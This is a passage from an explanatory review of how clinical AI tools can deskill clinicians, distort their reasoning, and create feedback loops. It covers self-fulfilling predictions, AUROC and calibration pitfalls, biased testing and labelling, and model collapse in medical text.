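The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested endoscopists under different conditions and counted different polyps. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. The Polish study also counted adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian study excluded polyps under 5 mm. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate for advanced adenomas did not change, so they may have been missing mainly small ones. If so, the Norwegian measure would probably not have detected the same decline.

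The endoscopists also differed in how much they gained from the software. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Endoscopists who never relied on the software had little reason to lose skill when it was removed. The statistical results also overlap. The interval for the adjusted Polish odds ratio was 0.53 to 0.89, so a true fall of 11% to 24% in the odds of detection would fit both studies.

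A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about it, the researchers followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. As in Poland, the endoscopists did some procedures without AI after the software had come into use. Detection in those procedures did not decline, and it rose among endoscopists who had started with a rate of at least 25%. However, the research team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of ordinary learning could again have masked an effect. (The editorial describes the Polish fall as worst in less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 were veterans.)

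The Japanese result makes it less likely that every clinic will see a drop like the Polish one, but it does not rule out smaller or temporary losses. Researchers did not randomly assign endoscopists to regular AI use or no AI use in any of the three studies.

### Trainees

There is less evidence on never-skilling, and the Norwegian trial bears on it only indirectly. The trial's inexperienced endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so they had learnt the basics without AI. Never-skilling is a greater worry for trainees who have the software from their first day.

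AI assistance could hide gaps in trainees' unaided skill. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the adenoma detection rate* (Bernhofer, Prosenz and colleagues, 2025), an Austrian study, reports that trainees with fewer than 500 colonoscopies found adenomas in 42.9% of patients when they had AI, slightly more than experts using the same software (39.8%). Trainees at the same hospital in earlier years, without AI, found them in 21.5%. A supervisor who saw only the assisted results would conclude that the trainees were as good as the experts. The study was small, the patients differed between groups, and the researchers did not test the AI-assisted trainees without AI. Bernhofer and colleagues suggest that AI might make it possible to train endoscopists at an early stage without constant direct supervision, but that would also remove the person best placed to notice a missing skill.

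The argument that AI causes never-skilling in diagnosis rests on reasonable predictions from how people learn, rather than on measurements of trainees. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that trainees who always let AI produce the first list of possible diagnoses get no practice at producing one themselves. Cottingham (2026) reports another group's proposal that the damage could happen in three ways: students may not develop the reasoning because they are given the answers, they may not learn when to trust an AI output, and they may get worse at noticing their own uncertainty.

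### Changes in diagnostic reasoning

To make a diagnosis, a doctor gathers information, lists possible causes and weighs the findings for and against each. Seeing an AI model's answer first could change any of these steps, even if the final diagnosis is correct.

A model's suggestions could shorten the list of diagnoses a doctor considers, because a doctor who already has a plausible answer has less reason to look for others. This may be why the radiologists rarely looked beyond GPT-4's list of five diagnoses. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues may have had the opposite problem and stuck to their own first list. Their reasoning scores were much the same with and without GPT-4, and Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the difference. Access to the model therefore probably did little harm to their reasoning, at least within a single session.

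Written cases are a poor test of whether doctors gather less information, because the history and test results usually come with the case. Eye tracking measures this more directly in imaging, where clinicians gather information mostly by looking. Endoscopists searched less of the bowel wall with AI, but the British breast-screening readers in Sánchez's review changed how they looked only when the AI's prompts were wrong. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected AI support. AI can change how clinicians search, but the effect seems to depend on the task and on how the software presents its output.

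The clearest evidence that AI changes how doctors weigh findings comes from the experiments in which physicians trusted a meaningless drug-sensitivity label despite the outcomes they saw. The lower reasoning scores in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also suggest this. But these studies tested misleading output, so they do not show whether seeing correct answers every day also changes how doctors weigh evidence.

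They also do not show that the change lasts. Research suggests that people who use biased decision support may keep applying its recommendations when they later do the task alone, which would be mis-skilling. But claims about what months of AI use do to doctors' own reasoning come mainly from opinion papers and surveys. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* sets out five possible paths, two of them favourable. In one, AI frees doctors to concentrate on harder judgements, and in the other, their main skill becomes checking and adapting its output. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* makes the optimistic case and grades its own evidence as level V, which is expert opinion. The survey in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked lung specialists about the perceived risk of deskilling, so it cannot show whether they have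 lost any skill.

### Which skills clinicians can afford to lose

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish results show "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to tell dangerous growths from harmless ones. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the software is absent or misleading, and they accept that preserving those skills takes regular practice without AI.

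They compare clinical AI to calculators and autopilot. Calculators suit their case better, because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics, but calls the resemblance superficial. Autopilot supports their case less well, because Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, in their reply to the letters, cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying.

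Clinicians can probably give up a skill safely if the system rarely fails at the task, or if someone else will notice when it does. In colonoscopy, the skill of spotting adenomas that the software misses does not meet the second condition, because a missed adenoma may go undetected for years. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* found no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers, but it warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire the unaided competence they need to recognise its errors.

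Clinicians' unaided skill matters in a feedback loop because they both check the model and supply the labels that developers use to judge and retrain it. Suppose 300 patients have an adenoma. The software marks 240 of them, and the endoscopist confirms those and finds 30 of the 60 it missed. The records then show only 270 patients with adenomas, so the software appears to have a sensitivity of 89% (240/270), although its true sensitivity is 80% (240/300).

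If the endoscopist becomes less vigilant and finds adenomas in only 10 of the 60 patients the software misses, the records show 250 patients with adenomas, and the software's apparent sensitivity rises to 96% even though the software has not improved. Another 20 patients go home with an undetected adenoma, which raises the number wrongly recorded as clear from 30 to 50. Those wrong labels could be used to train the next version.

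## How acting on a prediction changes the recorded outcome

Acting on a risk score can leave a patient's record that is accurate but no longer shows whether the score was right, as in the earlier example of a patient who avoided septic shock after an alert. This differs from a case in which an endoscopist misses an adenoma and the record is wrong.

### Correct warnings that look like errors

Suppose a model flags 1,000 ward patients, estimates that each has a 30% risk of septic shock, and is exactly right about what would happen without extra treatment: 300 of them would go into shock. Doctors act on half of the alerts, and the treatment halves the risk. Shock then develops in 150 of the 500 patients whose alerts the doctors ignore and 75 of the 500 they treat. The hospital therefore records 225 cases instead of the 300 the model predicted.

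The two totals cannot show whether the model helped to prevent 75 cases of shock or was wrong. The record would show the same 225 cases if the alerts had made no difference and the true risk had been 22.5% all along. Anyone who compares the totals will conclude that the model overstates risk by a third, even if it helped to prevent those 75 cases.

The gap widens as the response to the alerts improves. The recorded risk is the untreated risk × (1 − share of patients treated × proportional reduction in risk), which here is 30% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 22.5%. If doctors acted on every alert, the record would show only 150 cases, and the model would seem to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) was among the first papers to describe this problem. It argued that the more effective a model and the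 treatment it prompts are, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

The model also seems to get worse at ranking patients. Suppose the ward has another 1,000 patients to whom the model gives a 10% risk and no alert, and 100 of them go into shock. When a model gives only two scores, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here the AUROC is 0.66 if doctors ignore every alert, 0.61 if they act on half of them and 0.56 if they act on all of them. It falls because acting on alerts makes the outcomes of flagged patients more like those of unflagged patients, as the hospital intended.

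Checking the score only in untreated patients works in the example because doctors chose whom to treat by lottery, so the untreated half had the predicted risk of 30%. Real doctors do not choose patients this way. According to *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, such a check can be biased because the algorithm influences who gets treated.

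Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, a reply to Lenert and colleagues, pointed out that treatment can distort predictions even before a hospital starts using a model. Developers train most models on data from patients who received the usual care of the time. If doctors treated nearly everyone with a certain set of symptoms, and most of them recovered, the model will give the next such patient a low risk score. A doctor who withheld treatment because of that score would be removing the very care that made it low.

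For this reason, Sperrin and colleagues argue that a doctor deciding whether to intervene needs the "treatment-naive" risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes. The 30% in the example is such a risk, but leaving treatment out of a model's inputs is not enough to make the model predict it.

As a remedy, Lenert and colleagues wanted developers to include interventions in their models, but Sperrin and colleagues replied that modelling them directly was not enough. One reason is that doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, so a model that has treatment as an ordinary input may associate treatment with bad outcomes and predict that it will do harm. Another is that doctors start and stop treatments as a patient's condition changes, and standard regression cannot properly separate the effects of the treatment from those of the condition. Sperrin and colleagues therefore called for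 causal methods that estimate a patient's risk under a specified treatment, an approach now known as prediction under intervention.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of a positive feedback loop. A model predicts that certain cancer patients have a poor prognosis, doctors give them palliative instead of curative treatment, and the patients' deaths seem to confirm what the model had learnt. Challen and colleagues were particularly concerned about models that learn continuously, because each round of learning could reinforce the prediction.

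Balcarcel and colleagues give a more detailed example involving ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), in which a machine supports the heart and lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably refuse it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Under the hospital's rule, the patient does not get ECMO and dies.

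The hospital applies the same rule to similar patients for five years. By 2025 hardly any have survived, and when developers recalibrate the model on the new records, it predicts a survival rate of 0%. ECMO may have improved, but nobody at this hospital would find out whether that helps transplant patients, because none of them receive ECMO.

The example is hypothetical, including its dates and percentages. It is most useful for showing that a patient's chance of survival is different from how much a treatment would improve it. Suppose that, of every 100 transplant patients, nine would survive with ECMO and none without it, while in another group 60 would survive with ECMO and 58 without it. A cut-off based on predicted survival would give ECMO to the second group, where it saves two lives per 100, instead of the first, where it saves nine.

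Withholding treatment after a model predicts a poor outcome is not always a mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that ECMO may be futile for some high-risk patients, such as a person with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. If treatment would not have helped, the patient would have died anyway, and the prediction did not cause the death. But the record looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved the patient.

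Doctors do use prognostic scores in this way. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that would probably be futile. They also describe how such a score could perpetuate unequal care. If a group of patients has had poor treatment in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors who act on those predictions may withhold effective treatment from them again.

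Computer scientists treat both loops as cases of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data that people later use to judge it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews the theory.

The theory changes what it means for a model to be accurate. Developers normally try to minimise a model's average error on a fixed population. Performative prediction instead uses the average error on the population as it is once the model is in use:

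PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using the model, and ℓ for its error on one case z. In the septic shock example, the predicted and recorded risks are both 30% if nobody acts on the alerts, but they differ by 7.5 percentage points if doctors act on half of them.

The type of feedback loop that develops depends on both the model and the clinicians. For example, a mortality score could lead doctors to call the intensive care team for one patient and to stop treating another.

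### Treatment withdrawn after cardiac arrest

Some of the best evidence on self-fulfilling predictions comes from patients who remain in a coma after doctors restart their heart. Doctors assess how likely these patients are to recover, and often withdraw life support if the outlook seems poor. Most of these predictions come from examinations and clinical criteria rather than AI models, but they leave the same gap in the record as an AI prediction would, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died after withdrawal would have recovered.

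Elmer, Cariou and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what continued treatment might have achieved in *Recovery potential in patients after cardiac arrest*. According to HealthDay's *Study looks at recovery potential in comatose patients who died* (2025), they studied 2,391 comatose patients treated at one academic medical centre between January 2010 and July 2022. At least three experts independently rated each patient's chance of recovery if life support had continued. For most of the patients who died after life support was withdrawn, the experts thought the chance was at least 1%.

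That does not mean most of these patients would have recovered, since a 1% chance is very small. Stopping treatment may still have been what they would have wanted. The ratings are also expert opinion, and the experts may have learnt what to expect from records in which withdrawal had already hidden some potential recoveries.

*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (2025) compares the actual outcomes of matched patients from studies that did and did not allow doctors to withdraw life support. When a patient met at least two of the criteria for a poor outcome in European guidelines, the researchers judged the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy negligible. When the prognosis was unclear, withdrawal was associated with a lower chance of a good functional outcome.

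This second result is more direct evidence that acting on a pessimistic prediction can produce the predicted outcome. It is not conclusive, because the paired patients came from different studies, and other differences in their condition or care could explain some of the gap. Still, the pattern makes sense, because withdrawing treatment can do much more harm when doctors are unsure of the prognosis than when the patient has almost no chance of recovery. A clinical model that reduces an uncertain prognosis to a single figure below a cut-off could therefore be dangerous, especially if doctors defer to it.

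Both studies support a link between withdrawing treatment and the outcome, but neither tested whether an AI score makes doctors withdraw treatment more often.

### Why a rising AUROC can mean harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model's AUROC can rise even when using the model harms patients. Their main example is a cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, because it has side effects and some patients get little from it. The centre decides to reserve the treatment for patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

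Some invented figures show what happens to the AUROC. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones.

| Who receives radiotherapy | Slow tumours: alive at six months | Fast tumours: alive at six months | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

The outcome is survival, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, the group the model gave a higher chance of survival. When everyone receives radiotherapy, sensitivity is 70 out of 120, or 58%. Specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours, 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The AUROC is the average of the two, 0.60. Under the new policy both are 70 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.70. Twenty more patients have died, and the model looks better because all the extra deaths are in the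 group it gave a lower chance of survival.

If radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, as Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume, the centre should have done the opposite and treated only the fast ones. The same 120 patients would have survived and 100 would have avoided a useless treatment, but the AUROC would have stayed at 0.60. A centre that judged the two policies by AUROC would choose the harmful one.

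The proof behind this example covers a deliberately simple setting with two groups of patients, one treatment and a binary outcome. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same, and the outcome is neither certain nor impossible in either group.

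In this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if its use gives at least one group worse outcomes than before. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. Unlike the usual meaning of a self-fulfilling prophecy, this definition depends on how well the model ranks patients. A model can be self-fulfilling in this sense and still benefit patients.

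Only one group's treatment changes under the new policy, so only that group's outcomes change. The AUROC rises if this change widens the gap between the groups in the direction the model predicted, and falls if it moves outcomes the other way. A model is therefore always self-fulfilling if treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in both.

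If doctors use a model that predicts survival to reserve an effective treatment for likely survivors, its predictions will be self-fulfilling whatever the doctors did before. Using the model is harmful if they used to treat everyone, because patients with a poor outlook lose an effective treatment, but beneficial if they used to treat no one, because likely survivors now receive it. Both results hold however accurate the model is on historical data, so good performance in a validation study does not guarantee that using the model will help.

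Van Amsterdam and colleagues list all the combinations:

| Outcome predicted and who gets treatment | Treatment before the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome; treat those likely to have it | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good outcome; treat those likely to have it | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad outcome; treat those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
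| Bad outcome; treat those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the first row. A septic shock alert that prompts a new treatment belongs in the last row, where a falling AUROC means the alert prevented cases. A hospital that withdrew the alert because of its lower AUROC would lose a useful tool.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran numerical experiments with a range of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful self-fulfilling models even when the effects were not extreme. In some cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Harm also does not require the two groups to respond differently to treatment. In the invented figures, patients with slow tumours receive radiotherapy under both policies, so their survival rate stays at 70% however much the treatment helps them. If it raised survival by 20 percentage points in both groups, the table would be the same.

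The result is much harder to apply to a real hospital, because doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, they do not always follow a threshold, and most models give many different scores. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these complications to later work. The AUROC can also change for unrelated reasons, such as the new diagnosis codes at Beth Israel, so a hospital cannot conclude from the table that its model is safe.

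### What unchanged calibration means

In the radiotherapy case, a calibration check would detect the change that the AUROC misses. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 30% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that researchers check calibration much less often than ranking. Poor calibration after deployment also does not show whether the model did harm. The septic shock alert, for example, became poorly calibrated because it prevented cases.

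Good calibration is not a clear sign of success either. If a model was well calibrated before deployment and remains so afterwards, then, under the same simple assumptions, it has not changed the outcome it predicts. The proof, which van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give in an earlier version of the paper, rests on one equation for each group of patients:

change in outcome rate = change in share treated × effect of treatment

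For patients with fast tumours, the share treated fell from 100% to 0%, and treatment had raised survival by 20 percentage points. Survival therefore fell by 20 points (−1 × 20 = −20). Suppose instead that a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment. Its prediction for each group equals both the old and new outcome rates, so the change in outcome, the left side of the equation, is zero. Either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment they changed has no effect on the outcome.

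Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because a treatment with no effect on the recorded outcome can still have side effects and costs. If the cancer centre had stopped treating slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided a useless treatment, as the centre originally intended.

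The proof also requires each group to have its own score. Suppose instead that 200 patients share a predicted survival of 50%, and the hospital starts to treat them all. Because of a difference the model does not measure, the treatment raises survival to 60% in half of the patients and lowers it to 40% in the rest. Average survival stays at 50%, so the model still looks well calibrated even though the treatment has harmed 100 patients.

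Finally, the proof assumes that nothing else changes the patients' risk. Suppose the 1,000 flagged ward patients become sicker in ways the septic shock model does not measure, and their untreated risk rises from 30% to 40%. Doctors still act on half of the alerts, and treatment still halves the risk. The record then shows 200 cases among the untreated patients and 100 among the treated. The total matches the 300 cases the model predicted, even though treatment prevented another 100.

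## How tests, diagnoses and notes come to reflect the model

When treatment prevents septic shock, the patient is healthier and the record is correct. A model can also change the record while the patient's health stays the same. The model may influence which patients doctors test, experts may defer to it when they write the labels, and text it generates may end up in the notes.

### Who gets tested

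A disease gets into the record only if somebody looks for it. If an alert leads doctors to test flagged patients more often, they will find more disease in those patients and miss the same disease in unflagged patients. Data teams often count a patient without a diagnosis as healthy, so a sick patient who was never tested can be mislabeled.

Randomised trials of AI applied to electrocardiograms (ECGs) show that this happens in practice. An ECG is a cheap, routine recording of the heart's electrical activity. The software uses it to estimate whether a patient has a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors confirm this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The trials randomised which patients' doctors saw the AI result. The condition should therefore have been about equally common in both groups, so a difference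 in recorded diagnoses reflects what the doctors did.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a trial with 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan. Among patients the AI rated as high-risk, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction within 30 days in 13.0% if they saw the AI result and 8.9% if they did not. If a hospital used these diagnoses to check the AI's warnings, the warnings would appear correct more often when doctors saw them, even though the software was no more accurate.

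Both figures are probably too low, because many high-risk patients never had a scan. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* that 34.2% of the flagged patients scanned in this trial had a low ejection fraction. If 13.0% of all flagged patients got the diagnosis, doctors must have scanned only about 38% of them. Doctors probably chose the patients who seemed more likely to have the condition, so the true share of flagged patients with it is between 13% and 34%.

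Ahmed and colleagues pooled three such trials. Doctors with AI results made 36% more new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%) than doctors without them, but ordered about as many echocardiograms in the two trials where doctors decided whom to scan. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the increase in diagnoses as high in the text but low in a table. The lower rating is partly because doctors knew whether they had received an AI result, which matters less here because the question is how doctors respond to the result.

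Patients the AI did not flag may have received fewer scans in EAGLE, a trial with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients in the United States. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the AI results steered scans towards flagged patients while total use stayed similar. The alerts encouraged this because, as *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains, doctors got an email only when the result was positive, and another if they neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for refusing.

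A hypothetical example shows how this affects a model's apparent performance. Of 10,000 patients, 500 have a low ejection fraction. The model flags 1,000 patients, including 300 of the 500, so its true sensitivity is 60%. The hospital does 2,000 scans a year, and doctors choose patients at random within the flagged and unflagged groups.

| | Flagged: scans and cases found | Not flagged: scans and cases found | Apparent sensitivity |
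|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors cannot see the flags | 200 scans, 60 cases | 1,800 scans, 40 cases | 60% |
| Doctors can see the flags | 560 scans, 168 cases | 1,440 scans, 32 cases | 84% |

The hospital finds twice as many cases with the same number of scans, which is a real benefit. But the model's apparent sensitivity rises from 60% to 84% even though the model has not changed, and the number of unflagged patients with an undiagnosed weak heart rises from 160 to 168.

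If S is the true sensitivity and r is how many times more often doctors test flagged patients than unflagged ones, then:

apparent sensitivity = S × r / (S × r + 1 − S)

In the example, r is 56% divided by 16%, or 3.5. The formula also applies to a model with no predictive value. If the software flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 patients at random, its true sensitivity would be 10%. Even without any treatment, the same difference in testing would create a positive feedback loop by raising the apparent sensitivity to 28% and making flagged patients seem 3.5 times as likely as the others to have the disease.

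Real doctors also test unflagged patients who have symptoms, so the distortion should be smaller for diseases that soon cause symptoms. It should be largest for conditions without noticeable symptoms, which are also the ones hospitals most want a model to screen for.

### When a prediction replaces the test

Some models are meant to reduce testing. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe a system at Stanford for running such models inside the hospital's record software. They tried it with 12 models that predict whether a blood result will be abnormal. Each model ran when a doctor signed the order for the test, and another program later paired the prediction with the result. The doctors never saw the predictions and the tests went ahead as usual, so the missing-label problem did not arise.

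A feedback loop could arise if a hospital showed a model's predictions to doctors. Suppose the model predicts that 1,000 potassium tests will be normal, but 50 of them would be abnormal. If doctors cancel all 1,000, those 50 errors never appear in the record. The only tests left are those the model predicted would be abnormal, so its measured sensitivity is 100%. Corbin and colleagues warn that ignoring feedback can make measured performance very different from actual performance.

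Selective testing also changes a model's inputs. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, review methods that use the fact that doctors measure sick patients more often. In one study they cite, the timing of a laboratory test predicted death better than its result did. Most of the methods add an input that records whether a test was done or how many were done. Once an alert prompts some of the tests, that input partly records which patients triggered the alert. Sisk and colleagues caution that these models may not transfer to places with different measurement routines. An alert can also change the routine within a single hospital.

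If a model flags one group of patients less often than another, doctors may diagnose that group less often too. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to show how underdiagnosis can grow even without AI. When doctors diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones, studies based on diagnosed patients underestimate how common and how varied the disease is. Doctors who rely on those studies then miss more of the mild cases. The same can happen with a demographic group whose symptoms doctors don't expect.

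### Sepsis, where the order is part of the label

An alert can influence whether a doctor orders an echocardiogram but not what the scan shows. Sepsis labels are more vulnerable to the alert's influence, because their definition can include whether a doctor ordered a test.

The research definition of sepsis that Yang and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and microbiological samples. The patient's SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are failing, must also rise by at least two points between 48 hours before those orders and 24 hours after them. Without those orders, a patient isn't counted as having sepsis, however much the score rises.

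Suppose the SOFA score rises by two points in 200 patients for reasons other than infection, and a sepsis alert goes off for 100 of them. Doctors order antibiotics and cultures for 50 of the patients with an alert and, to be safe, for 20 of those without one. All 70 meet the definition of sepsis, whatever the cultures grow. As a result, 50 of the alerts appear correct, though only about 20 of those patients would have been labeled as having sepsis without the alert.

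In the Boston intensive care records, the recorded onset of sepsis moved later as doctors took fewer early samples, but Yang and colleagues found no major change in antibiotic use. Most of the drop in samples was between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., which suggests a change in staff routines more than a change in infections. The change in routines was probably unrelated to an alert, so the Boston data cannot show how many extra sepsis labels an alert creates.

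The effect is also hard to isolate because a good sepsis alert changes outcomes. Early antibiotics may prevent organ failure, which removes some labels, while extra cultures add others. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the sepsis rate unchanged even though the label now describes different patients.

### Labels written with the AI in view

For many imaging tasks, the label is an expert's judgement. If the expert saw the AI's output first, the label is no longer an independent check on it.

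Suppose a tool flags 90 of the 100 cancers in a set of mammograms. Radiologists who can see its marks confirm all 90 and find 4 of the 10 it missed. Measured against their reports, which contain 94 cancers, the tool's sensitivity appears to be 90/94, or 96%, when it is really 90%. If the radiologists become less careful and find only 1 of the 10, the apparent sensitivity rises to 90/91, or 99%. As with the missed adenomas in the colonoscopy example, the tool appears more accurate when people catch fewer of its misses.

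These figures are realistic. In the eye-tracking study, British readers who saw the software's prompts typically found about four in ten of the cancers it had missed, compared with seven in ten when they read without prompts. Readers who found 7 of the 10 would put the tool's sensitivity at 90/97, or 93%. So labels from readers who have not seen the AI's output are better but still overstate its sensitivity, because people and software tend to miss some of the same cancers. To get closer to the true 90%, researchers would have to follow the patients until the remaining cancers appeared.

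When readers defer to a model, its wrong marks can also appear correct. In cancer screening, a biopsy usually settles whether a marked spot is malignant. But when the label is itself a judgement, such as a grade for how suspicious an image looks, there is no independent result to correct a reader who accepts a wrong suggestion.

Labels of this kind make the tool already in use look better than its competitors. Suppose a rival tool finds 92 of the same 100 cancers, including 8 of the 10 that the first tool missed. The radiologists, who saw only the first tool's marks, recorded 4 of those 10, and the rival found 3 of the 4. Measured against their reports, the rival scores 87/94, or 93%, and seems worse than the first tool, which scores 96%. The 5 cancers that the rival found but the radiologists did not record count as false alarms. A hospital that compared the two tools using its own reports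 would keep the less sensitive one.

The most direct experiments on labelling come from outside medicine. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations, some of them about health and vaccination in New York. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who saw suggestions often accepted them, which changed the overall mix of labels. The language models' measured performance rose significantly when Schroeder and colleagues scored them against the labels made with suggestions.

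The suggestions did not save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per New York excerpt without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions, so if a data team asked its annotators whether the AI had helped, they would probably say yes.

In *The LLM Effect* (2024), even expert annotators were influenced by a language model's suggestions. Their labels agreed with the model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions.

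Some of the increase in agreement could be real improvement, since good suggestions help people notice labels they would have overlooked. Student annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) were more accurate when they saw suggestions. They also rejected many wrong ones, including 99 where the model had labelled an irrelevant tweet as a comment on the topic. But an irrelevant tweet is much easier to spot than a missed tumour, and the mammography experiment with planted errors suggests that radiologists often fail to correct a wrong grade.

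### What happens when models learn from their own text

An AI scribe can write most of a note, not just change a few labels as a risk score may. Training later models on such notes could lead to model collapse, in which generative models lose variety and accuracy after being trained repeatedly on earlier models' output.

Rare findings can disappear by chance alone. Suppose 2 in 1,000 reports mention a rare fracture, and a model learns this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 new reports, there is about a 14% chance that none of them mentions the fracture, so the next model can't learn about it from those reports. If each model trains on the previous model's 1,000 reports, the chance that the finding has disappeared after four rounds is about 47%. Real models usually lose rare findings faster, because common text-generation settings avoid unlikely words.

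He and colleagues tested this with medical data. They trained a model on real records, had it write synthetic ones, trained a new model only on those, and repeated the process for four more generations. Each new model started from the same general-purpose version, so the damage came from the training text, not from repeatedly training one model. Their sources included 216,307 chest X-ray reports, 790 mixed clinical notes, 9,464 hospital discharge summaries and 1,000 glaucoma records from Beijing.

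The vocabulary of the X-ray reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation. Masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample the researchers examined. The number of distinct medical terms in the mixed clinical notes fell from 656 to 222. Useful advice in the discharge instructions, such as when to take medication or seek help, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words.

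A hospital that used vocabulary size to measure quality would have thought the glaucoma records were improving. Their vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but only because the model had begun to add irrelevant words. Terms for the different types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

He and colleagues also tested whether real images would keep a model's reports accurate. They gave it 9,781 real chest X-rays in every generation but replaced the radiologists' reports with reports from the previous generation's model. By the end, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique. The share of reports that stated there were no acute findings despite a critical one on the X-ray rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

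The preprint shows a clear general decline, but the exact rate of false reassurance, given as 40.3%, is uncertain because some of the results conflict. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the model reports pneumothorax in 95% of all images but also classifies 95% of them as normal.

He and colleagues also describe the later models as falsely confident, based on their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word well. In one experiment, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own text and 211.5 on real reports. This shows that the model had become very good at predicting its own repetitive sentences, but not that it would express more certainty to a doctor about a diagnosis.

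Two physicians then edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had written each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation, and an average of 87.6% from the last two.

### How close the experiment is to a hospital

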